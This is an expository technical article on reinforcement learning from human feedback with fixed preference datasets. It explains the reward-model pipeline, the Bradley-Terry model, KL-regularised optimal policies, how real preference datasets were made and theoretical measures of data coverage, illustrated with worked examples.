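# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback on Fixed Preference Datasets: Data Coverage and the Reference Policy

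## Background: how human comparisons train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two or more outputs and mark the one they prefer, and a learning algorithm then changes the system so that it produces outputs like the preferred ones more often. The method suits goals that are easy to recognise but hard to specify, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary. It became widely known in 2022 with ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained this way.

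Researchers often study RLHF in a restricted form, in which the algorithm learns about human preferences only from a fixed dataset. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) call this offline alignment in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. A developer samples pairs of responses from an existing language model, people label each pair, and training proceeds without further labels. This is cheaper and simpler than collecting labels throughout training, but the labels cover only responses the existing model wrote, and training is meant to produce better ones.

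Preference training is now one stage among several. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on raw text: imitation of good examples, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives the same sequence. Preferences still matter for qualities that no program can check. The RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, targets these qualities. In that stage, the model writes new responses during training and a ready-made scoring model rates them, rather than the model learning from a fixed preference dataset.

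### The pipeline

The historical template is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from the language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Its training method drew on three earlier papers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players by asking people to compare clips one or two seconds long, and needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language models and taught GPT-2 a cheerful or vividly descriptive style with 5,000 comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred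 the summaries from its 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%.

The pipeline begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, prompted with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It gave the right name, then continued with text about state governors, an international treaty on plant varieties and the properties of the calendar year 2009.

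Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Imitation teaches a model to answer prompts, but it is a crude way to improve the quality of the answers. Stiennon and colleagues point out that it does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and that it pushes the model towards poor demonstrations as much as good ones.

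Comparisons address this weakness because they indicate which of two responses is better. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons, and the dataset covered 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Most of the responses came from supervised models, but some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning, so InstructGPT is close to the fixed-dataset problem but doesn't match it exactly.

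Ouyang and colleagues then trained a reward model on these comparisons. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good the response is. They built it from an SFT model by removing the final layer, which produces token probabilities, and training the network to output a score instead.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the SFT model so that its responses score higher on the reward model. The model responds to another 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scores each response, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Contractors preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT's output 85% of the time.

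### Policies, trajectories and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent in a state takes an action and moves to a new state. A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory, written $\tau$, is the whole sequence of states and actions. As Lambert explains, the probability of a trajectory is the probability of its first state multiplied, at each step, by the probability that the policy gives to the action taken and the probability that this action leads to the next state. The policy determines only the action probabilities, and the environment determines the rest.

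A reward is a number that measures how good an action or a trajectory is, and the usual aim is to find a policy with the highest expected reward.

A language model is a policy too. At the token level, its state is the text so far and its action is the next token. Most work on RLHF instead treats the prompt $x$ as the state and the complete response $y$ as a single action, after which the episode ends. This kind of one-step decision problem is called a contextual bandit, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) treat InstructGPT as one in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. In this setting, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, which equals the product of the probabilities of each token in $y$ given the text before it.

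Suppose a programmer asks a model why some code crashes, and the model can give only three responses. Response A restates the error message, B suggests a workaround, and C finds the bug. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 3. The SFT model writes A with probability 0.60, B with probability 0.39 and C with probability 0.01.

### From preferences to rewards

People in this pipeline never report a reward; they only choose. To get from choices to numbers, RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

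$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

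In the example, B beats A with probability $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%. C beats B with probability $\sigma(2)$, about 88%, and beats A with probability $\sigma(3)$, about 95%. So even a labeller whose choices follow the model exactly picks the workaround over the correct diagnosis about one time in eight.

Fitting a reward model means running this formula backwards. Given $n$ labelled pairs, with $y_w$ the response that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one, training searches for the reward function $\hat r$ that makes the observed choices most probable. That is the same as minimising

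$$L(\hat r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x_i,y_{w,i})-\hat r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred response well above the other, and large when it scores the preferred response well below. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues chose this constant so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average.

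To test how well reward models predict human preferences, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained models on the labels from four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of contractors in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. The contractors agreed with each other at a similar rate, so much of the remaining error probably reflects disagreement between people.

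### A penalty for moving away

Once a reward model is available, a policy can be trained to maximize its expected score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why this objective is flawed even when the reward is perfect. If one response has the highest reward, the best policy writes that response every time, losing the original model's variety and any useful information in its probabilities. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that better exploration or a more accurate reward would not prevent it, because collapse is the correct solution when the only goal is to maximize expected reward.

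A second danger comes from the reward model, which was trained on only certain kinds of text. Its scores may be unreliable for text that is very different, and optimising for high scores can lead the language model to produce such text.

The standard remedy for both is to charge the policy for departing from a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the SFT model. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

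$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, because it averages over the responses the trained policy writes. It rises modestly if the trained policy stops writing a common response, but rises a great deal if the trained policy often writes a response that the reference policy almost never writes. If the reference policy gives that response zero probability, the divergence is infinite. In the example, a policy that always answers C has a divergence of $\log(1/0.01)$, about 4.6, whereas one that always answers A has a divergence of $\log(1/0.60)$, about 0.5.

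Training then maximises the KL-regularised objective, averaged over prompts:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The positive number $\beta$ sets the weight of the divergence penalty relative to the reward. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference, and a small one lets it move further away to increase reward. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep it near the outputs that the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also needed it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only the style of a passage.

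### The optimal policy

This objective has an exact solution, which appears in Ziegler and colleagues' paper and which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in full. The derivation takes only a few lines. For a single prompt, put both terms under one average:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

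Since $r = \beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator looks almost like a policy, except that its values over all responses need not add up to one. Call their sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it. This defines a genuine policy,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

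and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. It is the reference policy with the probability of each response multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence that updates it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for entire trajectories. In practice, PPO only approximates the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found that it was still significantly short of the optimum after training on two million samples, though further training largely closed the gap.

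With $\beta=1$, the weights for the three responses are 0.60 for A, $0.39\times e\approx1.06$ for B and $0.01\times e^3\approx0.20$ for C. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.86, gives the second row of the table. The remaining rows follow in the same way, and the divergences use natural logarithms.

| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 3) | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
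| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Optimal for β = 1 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Optimal for β = 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 1.99 | 1.97 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4.61 |

At $\beta=1$ the most likely answer is still the workaround, B. C's reward is higher by 2, but that multiplies C's odds against B by only $e^2\approx7.4$, and the reference policy produces B 39 times as often as C. C overtakes B once $\beta$ falls below about 0.55. At $\beta=1$, always answering C scores 3 − 4.61, or about −1.6, under this objective, which is worse than the unchanged reference policy at 0.42 and the optimum at 0.62.

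These figures use the true rewards, which a developer training on human judgments doesn't have. Ziegler and colleagues did know the reward in one experiment, where an automatic classifier stood in for human judges. They estimated the optimal policy's reward by sampling many passages from the original model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$, but they couldn't do this for policies far from the original model because it would have taken too many samples. A developer with a fixed preference dataset has a harder problem, because even the rewards must be inferred from labels on a limited set of samples. C is the best response, but the model that generated the data writes it only about once in a hundred attempts. How can a developer learn from that data that the model should write C more often?

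## The fixed dataset: what it contains, assumes and reveals

If a developer samples 1,000 pairs of responses from the SFT model in the debugging example, only about 20 pairs will compare C, the best response, with a different response. Those comparisons are the only direct evidence about C in the dataset, and a reward model would have to infer anything else about C from similar responses.

### A formal definition

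A fixed preference dataset contains $n$ samples, each with a prompt, two trajectories and one label. To produce a sample, the developer draws a prompt $x$ from a distribution $\rho$. One sampling policy, $\mu_0$, then generates a trajectory $\tau_0$, and another, $\mu_1$, independently generates $\tau_1$. In the standard case both are the SFT policy. A labeller records $o=1$ for preferring $\tau_1$ and $o=0$ for preferring $\tau_0$, with probability

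$$P(o=1\mid\tau_0,\tau_1)=\Phi\big(r^*(\tau_1)-r^*(\tau_0)\big).$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward, and the link function $\Phi$ is an increasing function that turns a difference in reward into a probability. In the Bradley–Terry model, $\Phi$ is the logistic function $\sigma$. $V(\pi)$ is the average true reward of a policy $\pi$, without any KL penalty. The task is to use the $n$ samples, and no further labels, to find a policy $\hat\pi$ for which $V(\hat\pi)$ is at most a small $\varepsilon$ below the value of $V$ for a chosen comparator policy.

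Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) set the problem up this way in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Two other influential papers use slightly different versions.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the responses | Any joint distribution over K responses | Independent draws from μ₀ and μ₁ | Two independent draws from the reference policy |
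| Label | A ranking, or one preference if K = 2 | One preference | One preference |
| Link function | Bradley–Terry, extended to rankings | Any increasing function | Bradley–Terry |
| True reward | A weighted sum of known features | Any function of the whole trajectory, within a chosen class | Any function of prompt and response, between 0 and a maximum |

Zhu and colleagues draw the two responses from a joint distribution, so a developer can choose the second response because it differs from the first. Huang and colleagues use one policy as both the sampler and the reference, which simplifies the mathematics but doesn't describe a dataset whose responses came from another model. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) assumes less than any of these. In its general definition, the label may follow any probability rule that depends on the prompt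 and the two responses, so no underlying reward has to exist.

### What the definition assumes

The samples are independent, so one label has no influence on the next pair or label. Zhu and colleagues' result on reward estimation does not require the pairs to be independent. It takes them as given, however the developer chose them, and requires only that their labels be independent. Zhu and colleagues also prove that the estimate still converges when a ranking is split into overlapping pairs, as in InstructGPT, though fitting the ranking as a whole makes better use of a large dataset.

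One assumption is that all labellers follow the same rule, which doesn't change over time. A single function $r^*$ represents everyone's judgement, and any variation around it is random. Circular preferences, corrupted labels, and groups of labellers who want different things all violate this assumption.

This setup also assumes that the developer knows the link function. Choosing the wrong one often preserves the order of two responses but distorts the size of the reward gap between them. The size matters because the optimal policy weights each response's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$. Doubling every reward gap therefore has the same effect as halving $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty.

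Theorists also assume that the class of reward functions they consider contains the true one, an assumption called realizability. Zhu and colleagues take the features from a pretrained model with its last layer removed and learn only the weights on them. Here, realizability means that everything labellers care about can be expressed as a weighted sum of those features. Developers usually train the whole network, which makes the class much larger, but no one can verify that it contains the true reward function.

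Rewards are also bounded, which matters when labellers are unanimous. If all 100 labellers prefer C to A, the Bradley–Terry likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the two scores grows, so without a bound the best-fitting gap is infinite.

Finally, the data must cover the comparator policy, meaning that the sampling policy produces the comparator's responses often enough, as measured by a coverage coefficient. The same dataset can therefore cover one comparator but not another.

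### Two meanings of "offline"

Researchers call this the offline setting, but they disagree about what has to stay fixed. Agarwal and colleagues call a method offline if it draws no fresh responses from the policy during training, so they count DPO as offline, and training a reward model and then running PPO as online. Huang and colleagues count both as offline because both learn from the same fixed set of preference labels.

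Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the two questions in their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*. In reinforcement learning generally, they explain, "offline" means learning from a fixed dataset, and "online" means learning through continuing interaction with an environment. Training is "off-policy" when the trajectories that update the model come from an outside source, and "on-policy" when the model produces them itself. Four common procedures show why both distinctions are useful.

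| Procedure | New responses from the policy? | New preference labels? |
|---|---|---|
| PPO against a frozen reward model | Yes, throughout training | No |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | No | No |
| Human labelling in successive batches | Yes, between rounds | Yes, from people |
| AI judge during training | Yes, throughout training | Yes, from a model |

No matter how many new responses PPO generates, the frozen reward model still scores them based on the old labels. If the reward model overrates confident nonsense, PPO may produce a lot of it, and nothing in the procedure will reveal the mistake. PPO with a frozen reward model and DPO therefore both work from a fixed preference dataset, as defined above.

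Labelling in batches has been called both offline and online. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending large batches to labellers and retraining on all the labels collected so far, which they described as moving "entirely to the offline setting". Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, describe a similar cycle in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but they updated their models about once a week and called it "online" training. Each round in either project is a fixed-dataset problem, but the project as a whole is not, because people eventually judge what the newly trained policy writes.

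With an AI judge, each round can be as short as a single training step. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, in which the current model writes two responses, another language model picks one, and the DPO loss updates the policy. The judge replaces people because human labels at every step would cost too much. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents this kind of training as a way to overcome the mismatch between a fixed dataset and the model's current responses. The new labels reflect the judge's preferences, so they are evidence about people's preferences only to the extent that the judge agrees with people.

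### How real datasets were made

Four well-known datasets show how far practice departs from the definition. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of summaries. Bai and colleagues collected HH-RLHF, about 162,000 comparisons from conversations between crowdworkers and language models, but initially released only the part about helpfulness. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 instead of people to judge responses to 63,967 instructions. The most recent, NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), contains human judgements on 40,476 pairs.

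None of these datasets consists only of pairs sampled from one SFT policy. In the final training data of Stiennon and colleagues, about 27% of the comparisons are such pairs. About 44% include a summary written by a person, and another 13% pair two samples from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning. Others include a summary that scored highest of many under an earlier reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and write that they chose "what seemed best at the time".

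The first part of HH-RLHF comes closer. One 52-billion-parameter model wrote both responses in almost all of its 86,000 comparisons. However, that model had been trained to behave as if it had a prompt of example dialogues, rather than on human demonstrations. For the next 54,000 comparisons, the same model typically wrote 16 candidates and a preference model selected among them. The last 22,000 were collected over about five weeks from models trained with RLHF.

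UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3-Preference each draw on a pool of 17 models. For each instruction, UltraFeedback uses four models picked at random from a pool that includes GPT-4 and small open models. It also adds a different guiding principle to the prompt for each response, to make the answers more varied. HelpSteer3-Preference always pairs responses from two different models. A developer who trains a new model on either dataset will usually find no responses in it from that model's own SFT policy.

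The samples are not independent either. In HH-RLHF, the response the crowdworker chooses becomes part of the conversation, so the prompt for each later comparison shows the earlier choices. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scores all four responses to an instruction at once, and those scores yield up to six pairs.

Some of this dependence does little harm. Dueling bandit algorithms choose each comparison after seeing the results of earlier ones, and Zhu and colleagues note that the error bounds for this setting closely resemble their own, with slightly worse logarithmic factors. Influence on the labels themselves is more worrying. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which documents a vision-language model, describes giving human annotators a ranking of the responses by reward models as guidance. This speeds up the work, but an annotator who accepts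 a mistaken ranking adds the old model's error to the new dataset.

The assumption that labels follow one stable rule is better supported for some datasets than for others. Stiennon and colleagues checked for drift by repeatedly asking their workers to compare summaries from the same two sources, a supervised model and human writers, and the preference rate stayed roughly constant. Anthropic's crowdworkers interpreted "helpful" and "harmful" largely for themselves, and the pool of workers changed during the project. These workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

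HH-RLHF also combines two tasks with conflicting goals. Workers picked the more helpful response in one and the more harmful response in the other, so that researchers could study how the models fail. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly for helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. Training on both worked, at least for large models, but the resulting preference model is a compromise between two standards that the formal definition treats as one.

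HelpSteer3-Preference has a subtler version of the problem. Annotators from two companies rated pairs of responses on a scale from −3 to 3. Ratings from one company clustered around "better" for one response or the other, while ratings from the second clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the second company's prompts were easier.

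Agreement rates alone can't show whether labellers disagree because their own choices vary or because their tastes differ. The labellers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed with each other 72% of the time. If every pair had the same reward gap and everyone followed the Bradley–Terry model, each person would have chosen the better summary 83% of the time, and the gap would be about 1.6. But people with different tastes could produce the same rate even if each person's choices were perfectly consistent. Most comparisons had only one label, so the dataset provides little evidence for distinguishing these explanations, and the Bradley–Terry model treats both kinds of variation as chance.

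Filtering makes the labels look more certain. Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison in which the worker expressed the weakest available preference. Wang and colleagues collected three to five annotations per pair, kept the three that agreed best, removed the pair if those three still differed widely, and left ties out of reward-model training. They calculated their reported agreement score of 0.890, where 1 is perfect, after this filtering. Both procedures remove many of the close calls where the Bradley–Terry model predicts that labels will split evenly, so a reward model trained on the rest will probably exaggerate the reward gaps between responses. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better to keep.

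UltraFeedback departs furthest from the assumed labelling process. GPT-4 scores each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the response with the higher average is labelled as preferred, with no further element of chance. GPT-4 also judges its own responses in some pairs, and Wang and colleagues point out that it tends to favour them. When Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on this dataset alone, it predicted human choices in four other datasets with 66.8% accuracy on average. This is well above chance but leaves much of human preference unexplained.

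### What maximum likelihood recovers

Even if all the assumptions hold, fitting a reward model by maximum likelihood doesn't fully recover the true reward. Labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, so the loss given earlier depends only on score differences within each prompt. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Such a dataset therefore can't show whether a model's answer to a legal question is better than its answer to a coding question.

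This missing constant doesn't matter for training. Adding $c(x)$ to every reward for prompt $x$ multiplies every weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized into probabilities. The constant does matter when an algorithm has to measure its uncertainty. Zhan and colleagues judge a policy by how far its reward exceeds the average reward of a reference set of trajectories, because the data can limit the error in a difference in rewards but not in a single reward.

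We can learn even the differences only where comparisons connect the responses. We can draw a dot for each response to a prompt and a line between any two that a labeller compared. If the lines connect all the dots, directly or through other dots, the labels determine every reward up to the one constant. If C has no line to A or B, the labels place no limit on its reward relative to theirs. In the opening example, 1,000 pairs give about 468 comparisons of A with B, but only 12 of A with C and 8 of B with C. The other 512 pairs contain the same response twice, so they give no information about the rewards.

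Real prompts have far more than three possible responses, and most responses appear once, if at all. A reward model has to generalise from features that responses share. Zhu and colleagues analyse the simplest case, a linear reward

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y),$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ known features and $\theta$ is the list of weights to learn. Let $z_i=\phi(x_i,y_{1,i})-\phi(x_i,y_{0,i})$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$. The matrix

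$$\Sigma_D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top$$

records which feature differences the dataset contains and how often. They show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \|v\|_{\Sigma_D}=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma_D v}.$$

The left-hand side has a simple meaning. Squaring it and writing out the matrix gives

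$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D}^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\hat\theta^\top z_i-\theta^{*\top} z_i\big)^2,$$

which is the average squared error in the estimated reward gap, taken over the pairs in the dataset. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound on the typical error, while more features raise it. Zhan and colleagues prove a similar result for reward functions that aren't linear, with a measure of the size of the function class in place of $d$.

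The result limits the error only in the directions that the pairs compare. Suppose that every sampled answer to the programmer includes code, but only some explain it. Give each answer two features, one for code and one for an explanation. Comparing code with an explanation, (1, 1), to code without one, (1, 0), leaves a difference of (0, 1). The code feature cancels in every pair. We can learn from the labels how much an explanation adds to the score, but any weight on code fits them equally well, so the score of an answer without code is a guess. Zhu and colleagues also extend the bound to such directions by adding a small positive term to the matrix. In a direction without data, however, this bound adds essentially nothing to the initial assumption that the weights are bounded.

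Bai and colleagues trained their preference models only on responses written by language models. In one test, people wrote both answers: one admitted not knowing how US presidential elections work, and the other gave a polished explanation containing subtle errors. The preference models strongly favoured the polished answer. Bai and colleagues suggest that this kind of text was too unlike the training data.

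### Why near-certain preferences say little about size

The constant $C$ in the bound also reflects the difficulty of working out the reward gap from probabilities estimated from the labels. A small error in the probability produces a small error in the gap where the logistic curve is steep, but can produce a large one where the curve flattens out, near probabilities of 0 or 1.

When 100 people label the same pair, the estimated gap is 0 if 50 of them choose the first response and 0.08 if 52 do. It is $\log(97/3)$, or about 3.5, if 97 choose the first response, and about 4.6 if 99 do. Changing two votes therefore moves the estimate by 0.08 when the labels are evenly split, but by more than 1 when they are nearly unanimous.

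The slope of the logistic function at a gap of $z$ is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, and its inverse is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)}=2+e^{z}+e^{-z}.$$

The last column of the table shows roughly how many independent labels on one pair are needed to estimate its gap with a standard error of 0.5. It uses the standard large-sample formula, in which the variance of the estimate is 1 divided by the product of the slope and the number of labels.

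| Reward gap | Chance of choosing the better response | Inverse slope | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.0 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 20 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 38 |
| 3 | 95% | 22.1 | 89 |
| 4 | 98% | 56.6 | 226 |

Zhan and colleagues define $\kappa$ as the largest inverse slope over the permitted range of reward gaps. Their bound on the final policy's shortfall is proportional to $\kappa$, and the number of comparisons it requires is proportional to $\kappa^2$. If the largest possible gap rises from 1 to 4, $\kappa$ rises from about 5 to 57, and the required number of comparisons rises by a factor of about 124. Zhu and colleagues' bound contains a similar factor.

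This is a worst-case guarantee, and it overstates how many labels most datasets need. It applies the flattest part of the curve to every pair and doesn't account for near-certain labels also varying less. In the table, going from a gap of 1 to a gap of 4 raises the number of labels by a factor of 11, rather than the 124 that the guarantee implies. The growth is still exponential in either case, and a dataset with one label per pair has no repeated votes, so any estimate has to pool evidence from pairs with similar features.

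The logistic curve fits held-out comparisons fairly well. Bai and colleagues grouped these comparisons by the difference between the two responses' scores and checked how often people had chosen the higher-scoring response. Preference models trained only on helpfulness matched the logistic prediction closely, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. This tests the predicted probabilities only for responses like those in the dataset. Accuracy fell when both responses had high scores, which Bai and colleagues attributed to good responses being harder to tell apart, having closer scores and appearing less often in the dataset.

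## Data coverage: how much of the desired behaviour the dataset must contain

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) holds that any guarantee about the trained policy needs an assumption about coverage, because the labelled responses come from the sampling policy and not from the policy that training aims for. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) list limited coverage among the fundamental challenges of learning from any fixed dataset, not just preference data.

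Most measures of coverage start from the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$, which is how many times more often a policy $\pi$ writes a response than the sampling policy $\mu$ does. The ratio limits how much an error can grow when the policy changes. Let $e(x,y)$ be the reward model's error on a response. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e^2]=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,e^2\right]\le\left(\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right)\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2].$$

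Jiang and Xie (2025) use this step in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* to turn accuracy on the data into a guarantee about a new policy. In the debugging example, suppose the reward model's average squared error is only 0.01 on the SFT model's responses. Nearly all of that could come from C, because a squared error of 1 on 1% of the responses adds 0.01 to the average. The reward model's average squared error would then be 1 on the responses of a policy that always writes C, a hundred times larger.

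### Definitions, from strongest to weakest

All-policy coverage requires the ratio to stay below some constant for every policy considered. If these include every possible policy, one of them always writes the response that $\mu$ writes least often, so $\mu$ must give every response a reasonable probability. With $N$ possible responses, the rarest has a probability of at most $1/N$, so the constant is at least $N$. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ responses of ten tokens each. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) calls all-policy coverage extremely hard to satisfy in practice for this reason.

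The condition is so demanding because an algorithm that maximises its estimated reward can be misled by an error in the estimate for any response, not just the best one. Suppose the SFT model occasionally writes a misleading answer, D, with a reward of −1, and D appears in the dataset once, in a comparison with B. The labeller picks D with probability $\sigma(-2)$, about 12%. If that happens, maximum likelihood gives D the highest score that the bound on rewards allows, and a policy that maximises the score will write D. Jiang and Xie describe the same failure for an algorithm that chooses among several options after trying one of them only a few times.

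A weaker condition limits the ratio only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most some $\varepsilon$. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) calls this local KL-ball coverage. A KL penalty is meant to keep training inside this region. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the policy that maximises the penalised score has a divergence of at most $2R'/\beta$.

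However, a small divergence does not guarantee a small ratio. The divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a rare response can have an enormous ratio without making the divergence large. Song and colleagues calculate that the ratio for a response $y$ can be as large as $e^{\varepsilon/\pi(y\mid x)}$. A policy with a divergence of 1 could therefore produce a response 1% of the time, about $e^{100}$ times as often as the reference policy does. Song and colleagues also assume that the reference policy produced the data. If another model did, staying close to the reference does not ensure any coverage.

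Single-policy coverage limits the ratio for only one comparator policy. The dataset may contain almost nothing about most responses, as long as it contains enough of those the comparator produces. Huang and colleagues call a guarantee under this condition the gold standard, because it ensures a policy about as good as the best one that the data cover well. Only algorithms that treat poorly covered responses cautiously achieve this guarantee.

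The largest ratio is a crude measure even for a single policy, since one rare response can determine it. Huang and colleagues instead use the average

$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right],$$

with the reference policy as $\mu$. This never exceeds the largest ratio, and it is the natural quantity for bounding the error in a policy's average reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

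$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big|=\left|\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,e\right]\right|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big)^2\right]\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2]}=\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2]}.$$

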